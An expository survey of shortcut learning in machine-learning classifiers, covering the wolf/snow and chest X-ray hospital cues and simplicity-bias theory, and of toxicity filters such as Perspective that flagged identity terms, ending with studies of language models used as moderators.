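In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a popular collection of messages from internet discussion groups. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. The posts contained headers and authors' names that identified the group but had nothing to do with religion. After the researchers removed many of these words, a second classifier scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who trusted the held-out test would therefore have chosen the classifier that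 did worse on the web pages. The second classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the posts, either because some misleading words remained or because web pages are different from posts.

The same work is the source of a story about a network that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. To see whether people would notice the flaw, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They wrote that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally", though people sometimes tell the story as an accident. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue after looking at the classifier's answers, and 25 did so after they also saw which parts of each image had influenced it. The experiment is evidence about explanations, not about how often shortcuts arise by themselves.

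In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a naturally occurring case from medicine, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

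A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Yet it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It could do better on the combined group because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking most Mount Sinai patients above most NIH patients puts most of the pneumonia cases near the top. A rule that used only the name of the hospital scored 0.861.

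Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping out the token would not have removed all the clues to the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each indicated the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

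### Why training favours the easier cue

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how well it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a square whose colour indicated the label 90% of the time and a circle whose colour was a less reliable guide. When the circle was much larger, a standard image network relied on it too heavily. In animal photographs, the background usually covers more of the image than the animal does, which may be one reason why networks use it. In tests on artificial data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards more available features, while linear models had little.

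A feature's simplicity also affects whether a network learns it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. One of their features separates the classes with a single cut, while another arranges them in five alternating bands, which takes four cuts. Networks trained on data with both features used the simple one and ignored the bands, even when noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy and the bands would have given 100%.

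They repeated this with pictures that each had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Exchanging the vehicles between images after training left the network's accuracy unchanged, while exchanging the digits reduced it to chance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result, reporting that the strongest components of networks trained on the same task do generally detect the vehicles. If both findings hold, a network can contain the harder feature while its answers depend on the easier one.

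The way networks are trained adds to the problem. Under the usual loss function, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once an easy cue has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the example has one-fiftieth of its earlier influence and does little to teach the network a second feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. A slight shift that lets a network separate the classes along one axis is enough to make it ignore the other axis. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to animals that have learned that a light predicts food and sometimes fail to learn a second, equally good signal.

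*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for this race between features. Suppose the real feature always agrees with the label and has strength β_c, while the spurious one has strength β_s and agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. When a linear model starts to learn, each weight grows in proportion to the feature's strength multiplied by the difference between how often it agrees and disagrees. The spurious feature therefore takes the lead if

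β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A background that agrees with the label 95% of the time needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the animal, compared with twice as strong at 75% agreement.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a stronger result for a small two-layer network. Their label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. The four sentences about love and hate have the same structure, which has order 2 in Minsky and Papert's terms. A third input is spurious, has order 1 and agrees with the label in nearly all examples. The network learns this input first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up right on almost every example in which the third input agrees with the label and wrong on almost every exception, even with roughly as many examples as would have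 been enough to learn the pair without the third input. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the pair too, but does not unlearn the shortcut.

More data can help, but not always. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of exceptions it leaves. With more examples, a longer rule removes enough additional exceptions to justify its length, so a network abandons a crude shortcut. With still more, it may also become worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that is just as unreliable. The training procedure matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the standard procedure with a newer one called Muon, which makes a network learn several features at a more even pace.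 Muon did better than the standard procedure when a spurious pixel was bright, but worse when the pixel was faint.

### How much small patches can do

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the main test of object recognition. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that did well on this test but could not recognise the shapes of whole objects, an ability many people had assumed a high score required. The network scored each small patch of the picture separately for every category and averaged the scores, ignoring where the patches were. Like Minsky and Papert's machines with tests of limited size, it could only add up local evidence.

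With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, the network's top five choices included the correct category 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels the figure was 80.5%, which matched the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. The patches also showed that the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch to be photographed.

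This shows that the ImageNet test does not require whole shapes, but not whether ordinary networks ignore shape. Geirhos and colleagues had argued that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture, partly because networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures also spread the false texture over the background, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, rather than making two cues compete, and compared networks with 20 people.

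| Remaining share of original accuracy | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture cut into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% |

The network with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed away the texture, so it depended much more on small pieces of outline than on texture. Modern training reduced this dependence in the same architecture, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. However, several other networks with modern training were still just as dependent on local shape.

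### Taking the cue away from recent models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from very large collections of pictures and text. According to Burgert and colleagues, models trained on images paired with text came closest to people in their use of features, so broad training seems to help, but it does not remove the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model from 2024, on pictures that show an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of them. Further training to suppress the association reduced this to between 12% and 23%. The surroundings can also be useful evidence, so this kind of correction may cause errors on ordinary photographs.

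*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that all kinds of vision-language models, including the best of the 15 it tested in 2025, frequently relied on spurious cues. Training on artificial examples of some cues lowered the models' overall performance but improved their results on cues that were not in the training examples, which suggests that they had learned something general about checking the scene.

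Some tests check whether a model still answers correctly after losing information it should need. According to *PragMatch* (2026), Chi and colleagues found in 2025 that vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagram removed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns or shuffled the words in tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. A model that still answers correctly must be using something other than the meaning of the sentences. They also checked eight large language models for signs of having memorised the tests, and found no link between a model's exposure to a test and its ability to withstand these changes. Their best evidence came from 368 new items that no model could have seen, and they concluded that the familiar tests contain shortcuts.

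Only a model that reasoned before answering behaved differently. This exception matters because the leading models of 2026 generally reason first, and other studies have left such models out. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), for example, reports that language models associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects and do worse when a pattern appears with another subject, but it does not cover reasoning models. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are also speculative, since the researchers could not determine whether those models were trained on the data containing the association.

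### Normalisation and augmentation

Philco's engineers removed absolute brightness with a filter. Developers today still standardise brightness and contrast, but they also use augmentation, which trains a network on bright, dim, cropped and mirrored copies of each picture with the same label. Brightness then no longer predicts whether a picture shows a tank, so the network has to use other features.

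The best recent figure is the rise from 28% to 62% in the shuffled-picture experiment. Burgert and colleagues name augmentation as a likely cause, but the modern training also ran longer and penalised large weights more heavily, so augmentation's share of the gain can't be determined.

Augmentation only protects against changes that the developer thought of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used a different make of scanner from the wards and stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal, which would have been easy to standardise, only after a network had told the two departments apart without error and they looked through the images. The wrong augmentation can also destroy evidence. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images rely heavily on colour, so random recolouring, which is harmless in pictures of cars, could hide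 signs of disease.

### Balancing the data

If pneumonia is equally common in both hospitals, knowing the hospital does not help to predict it. Zech and colleagues tested this by drawing five training sets from their data. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
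|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Since the sets differed only in how the cases were divided, this is strong evidence that the networks had used the hospital as a cue. Balancing removed the gap between the familiar hospitals and Indiana, but it also lowered the score on the usual test from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. A developer who looked only at that test would have rejected balancing.

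The benefit in Indiana is less certain. Only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The network trained on all the available data from the two hospitals, without balancing, had many more examples to learn from and scored 0.815 in Indiana. Discarding data to balance the training set may therefore hurt performance more than the shortcut did.

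Balancing also works only for the cue that someone has balanced. Within Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department, so a network could still have used the department as a cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, a network can do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

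### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also change the training objective and leave the data alone. The valley's photographs fall into four groups: sheep on grass, sheep on rock, goats on rock and goats on grass. The background rule is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, while the tail rule is right 80% of the time in each. Ordinary training favors the background rule because its average accuracy is higher, 95% against 80%. Training for the worst-off group favors the tail rule, since its lowest accuracy in any group is 80% and the background rule's is 0%.

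Sagawa and colleagues found that this is not enough for a large network. Their standard bird classifier had labelled every training image correctly, so its loss was close to zero in all four groups, with none much worse than the others. They therefore also limited memorisation, for example by stopping training early. Together, the two measures raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, with little drop in average accuracy.

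Someone first has to identify the groups, which requires knowing the spurious feature. Two popular methods try to reduce this work. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. It relies on the assumption that the first network learns the spurious feature sooner than the real one. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the trained network and adjusts only its last layer, on the assumption that the earlier layers have learned both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that neither assumption had a theoretical justification. Their theorem supports the first but counts against the second in extreme cases, because adjusting the last layer can do little if the network has barely learned the real feature.

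Another option is to provide extra information during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language descriptions improved results on images of birds against the wrong background.

### Features that are stable across sources

A developer can also penalise a network for keeping information it should not use. The developer trains a second network to predict, for example, the hospital from the first network's internal features, and adjusts the first network until the second fails. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applies this method to the direction from which an X-ray was taken. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, so the direction is a clue to how ill the patient is. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than both an ordinary network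 and earlier methods of handling such clues.

The method fails when an image's source fully determines its label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied this kind of data, which many groups had used early in the pandemic. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from NIH. A network that cannot tell these sources apart cannot tell which patients have COVID-19, so penalising it for recognising the source would also discourage it from using signs of the disease.

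DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on this data in the usual way, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers took images from the two sources and swapped the small markers that show left and right. This changed the networks' answers significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals.

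A feature may be stable across every source and still be a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse in two large collections once the researchers left out images with drains. The patients who most need a diagnosis have not been treated yet, so they have no drain. But hospitals everywhere use drains, so a method that looks for stable features would keep this one, and a test at another hospital would not reveal the mistake. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the half of their networks' performance that carried over to Spain, because cues such as the patient's sex and position carried over as well.

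### Rejecting doubtful cases

Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases works only if the classifier's probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier has learned the correct probabilities for the valley from both the background and the tail, and it rejects any photograph on which its confidence is below 90%. It will accept the photographs on which the two cues agree and reject the rest.

| | Valley | Other farms |
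|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 23% | 50% |
| Confidence in accepted photographs | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Accepted photographs labelled correctly | 98.7% | 80% |

The error rate among accepted photographs rises from 1.3% to 20%, although the confidence stays the same. The number of rejections more than doubles, so an attentive user would notice that something has changed. A classifier that had learned only the background would give no such sign, because it would assign 95% confidence to every photograph and reject none, yet it would be wrong about half of those from other farms.

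Deep networks can behave like the second classifier. Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the more complex features, so they remained highly confident even when several of those features contradicted the simple one. Combining the answers of several networks did not help because all of them had learned the same shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. When the training text contains a strong spurious association, a model gives the resulting false answer confidently and consistently. Detectors that look for low confidence or inconsistent answers therefore miss the error. Larger models make the same kind of error.

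Instead of relying on the network's own confidence, one can check whether a new case lies closer to training examples of the chosen label than to those of any other. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) reports that a score based on this comparison identified mistakes better than the classifier's confidence did, but only for data with a small or moderate number of measurements per case. The score may also miss a shortcut. If closeness depends mostly on the background, a goat on grass will lie close to the training images of sheep, and the label "sheep" could score well.

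### Whether data-set bias is exaggerated

Branwen, who traced the tank legend, thinks the story makes data-set bias seem more common and more serious than it is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network would be unlikely to confuse tanks with the weather. Developers standardise and vary brightness, and convolutional networks are built to respond to edges. Most networks are also first trained on ImageNet or a larger data set, where no single shortcut works for hundreds of categories photographed by thousands of people. A developer who checks which parts of an image influence the answer would soon notice if a network ignored the tank.

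Branwen adds that even the systems of Torralba and Efros did far better than chance on unfamiliar image collections, and that later studies usually found smaller drops in performance. In those studies, the networks that scored best on the collection they were trained on also tended to score best on others. One comparison found that an older method recognised horses by a photographer's copyright mark, while a deep network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse itself.

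For general object recognition this is largely convincing, but the X-ray networks had several of the same protections. Both Zech's and DeGrave's groups used convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, which still learned to recognize the hospital an image came from. Their training data lacked variety within each label, because most of the positive cases came from one source and most of the negative ones from another. People who assemble data on a rare disease often cannot avoid this. Branwen also expects bias to correct itself, since mistakes in use supply new training examples. As with the FLORA programs, that requires somebody to notice the mistake and provide the right answer.

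Branwen's own list of real cases includes one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group trained a network to identify 54 classes of insects. Student assistants photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The network did surprisingly well, but a map of the influential parts of the images showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Having many classes did not help, because each had its own bubbles. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even without knowing what this controls for. It is the only remedy that does not require anyone to think of bubbles beforehand, but only the people who take the photographs can use it.

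## Comment filters that marked identity terms as toxic, 2017 to 2026

Developers who train comment filters have to take comments as people wrote them, whereas a photographer can put insect specimens in random order. The best-known filter is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for how "toxic" the comment is. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Soon after Perspective's release, people noticed that it gave high scores to harmless sentences that merely named a group.

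### From ten raters to 63 million comments

Perspective grew out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) measured personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The pages held 63 million comments, too many for people to label, so the researchers paid crowd workers to label 115,737 of them, with at least ten workers per comment, and trained a classifier on the labels. The best versions used strings of one to five characters as features, which probably handle misspelled insults better than whole words do. The classifier predicted the combined verdict of ten workers at least as well as three other workers did together, and the researchers used it to label all 63 million comments.

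Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks. To get enough examples, Wulczyn and colleagues took two thirds of their comments from those that users blocked by Wikipedia for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. About 17% of these were attacks.

The classifier also received only the text of each comment, without the surrounding discussion or the author's history. Outsiders could therefore look for its weaknesses by typing in sentences, and other websites could use it. This design made it easy to move a classifier from one community to another, whereas the early builders of reading machines had trusted a machine because it did one job in one place.

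Mendon-Plasek describes the 63 million labels as judgements of toxicity, but they were judgements of whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Workers rated toxicity in a separate task, on a scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic".

### A label defined by its effect on readers

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make you leave a discussion". It kept the definition vague deliberately, and Perspective's project manager said that Jigsaw did not want "some central definition" of what is good and bad. The workers who labelled comments imagined whether each one would make people leave, without observing whether anybody did, and the classifier learned to predict their judgements.

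In their review, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to raters accepted either. It is also doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away. In one experiment cited in the review, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

Judgments of toxicity also depend on the reader. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 workers who labeled their data. The workers' agreement on personal attacks was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wulczyn and colleagues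 preserved some of this disagreement by training on the share of workers who saw an attack, so a comment flagged by seven out of ten was labeled 0.7. A classifier trained on these shares predicted the majority's verdict better than one trained on the majority's verdict itself. They still asked "who defines the truth" when a community adopts such a classifier.

According to the review, Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores for an even mixture of toxic and harmless comments. If a score of 0.87 is an accurate probability for that mixture, it corresponds to only about a 42% chance that a comment is toxic in a collection where 9.6% of comments are. The scores are also easy to misread as the share of readers who would object.

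### "I am a gay black woman"

In 2017 the technology site Engadget reported that Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring tool, gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% and "I am a man" a very low one, as Roberts (2017) recounts in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*. According to a copy of Engadget's report in the AI Incident Database, Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, had found such results by testing sentences on Perspective. Jigsaw later showed similar examples in slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" had scored 0.82, and a plain definition of a Muslim had scored 0.46.

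According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model had done well on the test data before the complaints, and Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Neither check could reveal the problem, because labels can all be correct and still be unevenly distributed. After the complaints, a second audit found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender had been labelled toxic. People often use these words in attacks, and the training data contained too few harmless uses to offset them.

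*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the paper's test data. It is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Term | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Comments with the term that are toxic |
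|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The developers' explanation fits "gay" very well, since in a formula like Maron's the word alone would multiply the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13. But comments with the word "black" were hardly more toxic than average, so the explanation fits that term poorly. Google's statement about "most comments" is true of only one term here, so it either describes a more skewed data set or is too broad.

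Identity cues other than identity terms, such as names, can also affect a score. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a critical blog post, notes that names such as DeShawn received higher scores than typical white American names. Perspective's developers attributed this to how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary, which contained all the typical white names.

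### Adding harmless examples

Suppose 100 training comments contain a certain term and 60 of them are toxic. A classifier that flags all 100 is right 60% of the time. If the developer adds 200 harmless comments with the term, 60 out of 300 are toxic, so flagging all of them is right only 20% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would take 500 added comments instead of 200. To recognise the 60 toxic comments, the classifier then has to use the other words in them.

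Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles for the terms with the most uneven counts, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average for the whole data set. They took 4,620 passages, assuming that published articles are not toxic. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length.

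They also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, to check that any improvement did not come just from having more data. They trained each version ten times.

For the test, they put identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, differences between terms must come from the terms themselves. They measured the inequality in false alarms as

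the sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPR(t)|,

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags and FPR(t) is the share for sentences with the term t. A second sum does the same for missed toxic sentences.

Both sums depend on the score above which the classifier flags a comment. Dixon and colleagues therefore added a measure based on the AUC, the ranking measure from the X-ray studies. Calculating the AUC separately for each term would hide the problem, because a classifier may rank comments about short people correctly among themselves but score all of them too high. The "pinned" AUC mixes each term's sentences with an equal number from the whole test set. If the classifier scores one group's sentences too high, its harmless sentences rank above other groups' toxic ones, which lowers the AUC.

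| | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Inequality in false alarms | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Inequality in missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Inequality in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

With about 50 terms, the sum for a single network could not exceed about 50, so these figures presumably pool the ten training runs. If so, the average term's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before balancing and by between 10 and 11 afterwards, a reduction of 29%. The random passages did not help, which is good evidence that the choice of passages mattered. The score on held-out comments barely changed.

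Encyclopedia articles do not read like comments, so a network might have learned only that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose. The improvement on sentences beginning "I am" is evidence against this, but the test templates are short and blunt and use a hand-picked list of terms. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later built a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity.

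It is less clear how far Jigsaw repaired the public service. The ConceptNet post criticized Perspective's demonstration page in 2018 for simply labelling text below a certain score as "not toxic". In a later test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* found that a comment beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32%, while one beginning "As a French man" scored 3%. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so outsiders could not tell which repair had changed the scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, when researchers rescored a well-known collection of texts in 2023, the number above the toxicity threshold had fallen by about half.

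### Errors that balancing leaves in place

Balancing the training data corrects a skewed weight, but it can't supply a missing combination of features, as the four sentences about love and hate showed, or information that the text doesn't contain. If 60 people use a sentence containing a slur with affection and 40 use the same sentence as an insult, a filter that receives only the text can classify at most 60 of the 100 uses correctly. Adding affectionate examples would lower the toxicity score of the insults too.

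People who condemn hate speech often quote it. VentureBeat reported that in a test by researchers at Oxford and three other institutions, Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such denunciations. The text of these comments usually contains the evidence needed to classify them, so a system that handled quotation and negation better could classify more of them correctly.

Dialect raises a different problem because the raters themselves may be mistaken. Hartmann and colleagues' review cites several studies in which toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, disproportionately flagged African-American English. If raters unfamiliar with the dialect label friendly remarks as toxic, having them label more comments will repeat the error. One proposed remedy was to tell raters more about the background of each comment's author. When Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw about the findings,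 a representative said that "context really matters" but did not say whether Jigsaw would adopt this remedy. Outsiders can measure the disparity, but because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, they cannot trace its cause.

Filters also miss abuse that contains no tell-tale word. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) quote a sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to five commercial filters, using several collections with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The abuse in one collection, Civil Comments, is mostly explicit and comes from news comments, while the abuse in another, ToxiGen, is mostly implicit and machine-written.

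| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(The table omits OpenAI's filter because its published error rates on ToxiGen do not match its published accuracy.)

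Perspective rarely flagged harmless text, which suggests that Jigsaw had greatly reduced the 2017 problem, at least at the threshold used here. Perspective may have had an advantage on Civil Comments, because Jigsaw's researchers had published that collection with labels from crowd workers. Perspective also missed three quarters of the implicit abuse. Google's other service had the 2017 problem in an extreme form. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

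Hartmann and colleagues' audit also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to a score. Seven years after the first complaints, filters across the industry still frequently relied on words such as "black".

### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity filter has fallen. Many websites are replacing such filters with language models, which can in principle overcome two of Perspective's limitations by following a written policy and reading the conversation around a comment.

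Perspective's errors also affected the training data of some of these models. Hartmann and colleagues note in their review that Google and DeepMind reported removing text flagged by Perspective from their language models' training data. Such filtering discards harmless text about gay people along with the abuse, whereas Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing identity terms to their training data.

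In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. The systems' agreement with these judgements ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Perspective scored near the bottom, but models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general ones. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so it was apparently reacting to the slur itself. All the systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

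The comparison is somewhat unfair because the community's raters were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while filters such as WildGuard received only the post. WildGuard's designers also meant it for requests to chatbots, and the general models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Still, a website that installs such a filter usually gives it no more information than Chance and Chang did.

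They also tried using the prompt to explain the difference between reclaimed and hostile use, which helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved the most, after they amended its policy to permit reclaimed language. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for hostile ones, so some of the improvement came from general leniency. Several models repeated the definitions' wording in their explanations regardless of which answer they gave.

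The much more common word "you" also misleads language models. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared several models' judgments with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. The table shows the share of harmless comments that each model flagged as toxic.

| | No "you" or "your" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify, an open filter similar to Perspective | 2.6% | 8.4% |
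| Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model | 12.1% | 50.9% |

Haiku flagged far more comments overall than the crowd did, which exaggerates the contrast. When Yue and Vance adjusted the thresholds so that every system flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the language models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with four or more such words as one with none. Detoxify, the older filter, had a weaker form of the same fault, with a ratio of 3.2.

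To check that the word itself was responsible, they replaced "you" with "they" in harmless replies deep in a discussion. Haiku's false alarms fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. For example, it called a friendly recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when the sentence used "you" but not when it used "they". Insults are often addressed to somebody, but so are most replies, so treating "you" as a sign of toxicity is a context failure.

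Replies address people more often than opening comments do, so the error also makes conversations falsely appear to grow more toxic as replies accumulate. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's.

Haiku and human raters used the preceding comment differently. When new raters saw about 9,900 of the replies together with the comment each one answered, they called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had seen the replies alone. But showing Haiku the preceding comment increased its false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

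Smaller tests also give mixed results. In *ToxiTwitch* (2026), two language models classified live chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. They caught 81% to 90% of toxic messages, but 63% to 75% of the messages they flagged were harmless, which the paper attributes to a lack of information about each community's habits. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that a short description of the video under discussion helped models find toxic comments they had missed without it. The description also led two models to wrongly flag a joke that a footballer deserved veteran status for a foul that had stopped a Serbian counter-attack.

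### What adding data repairs

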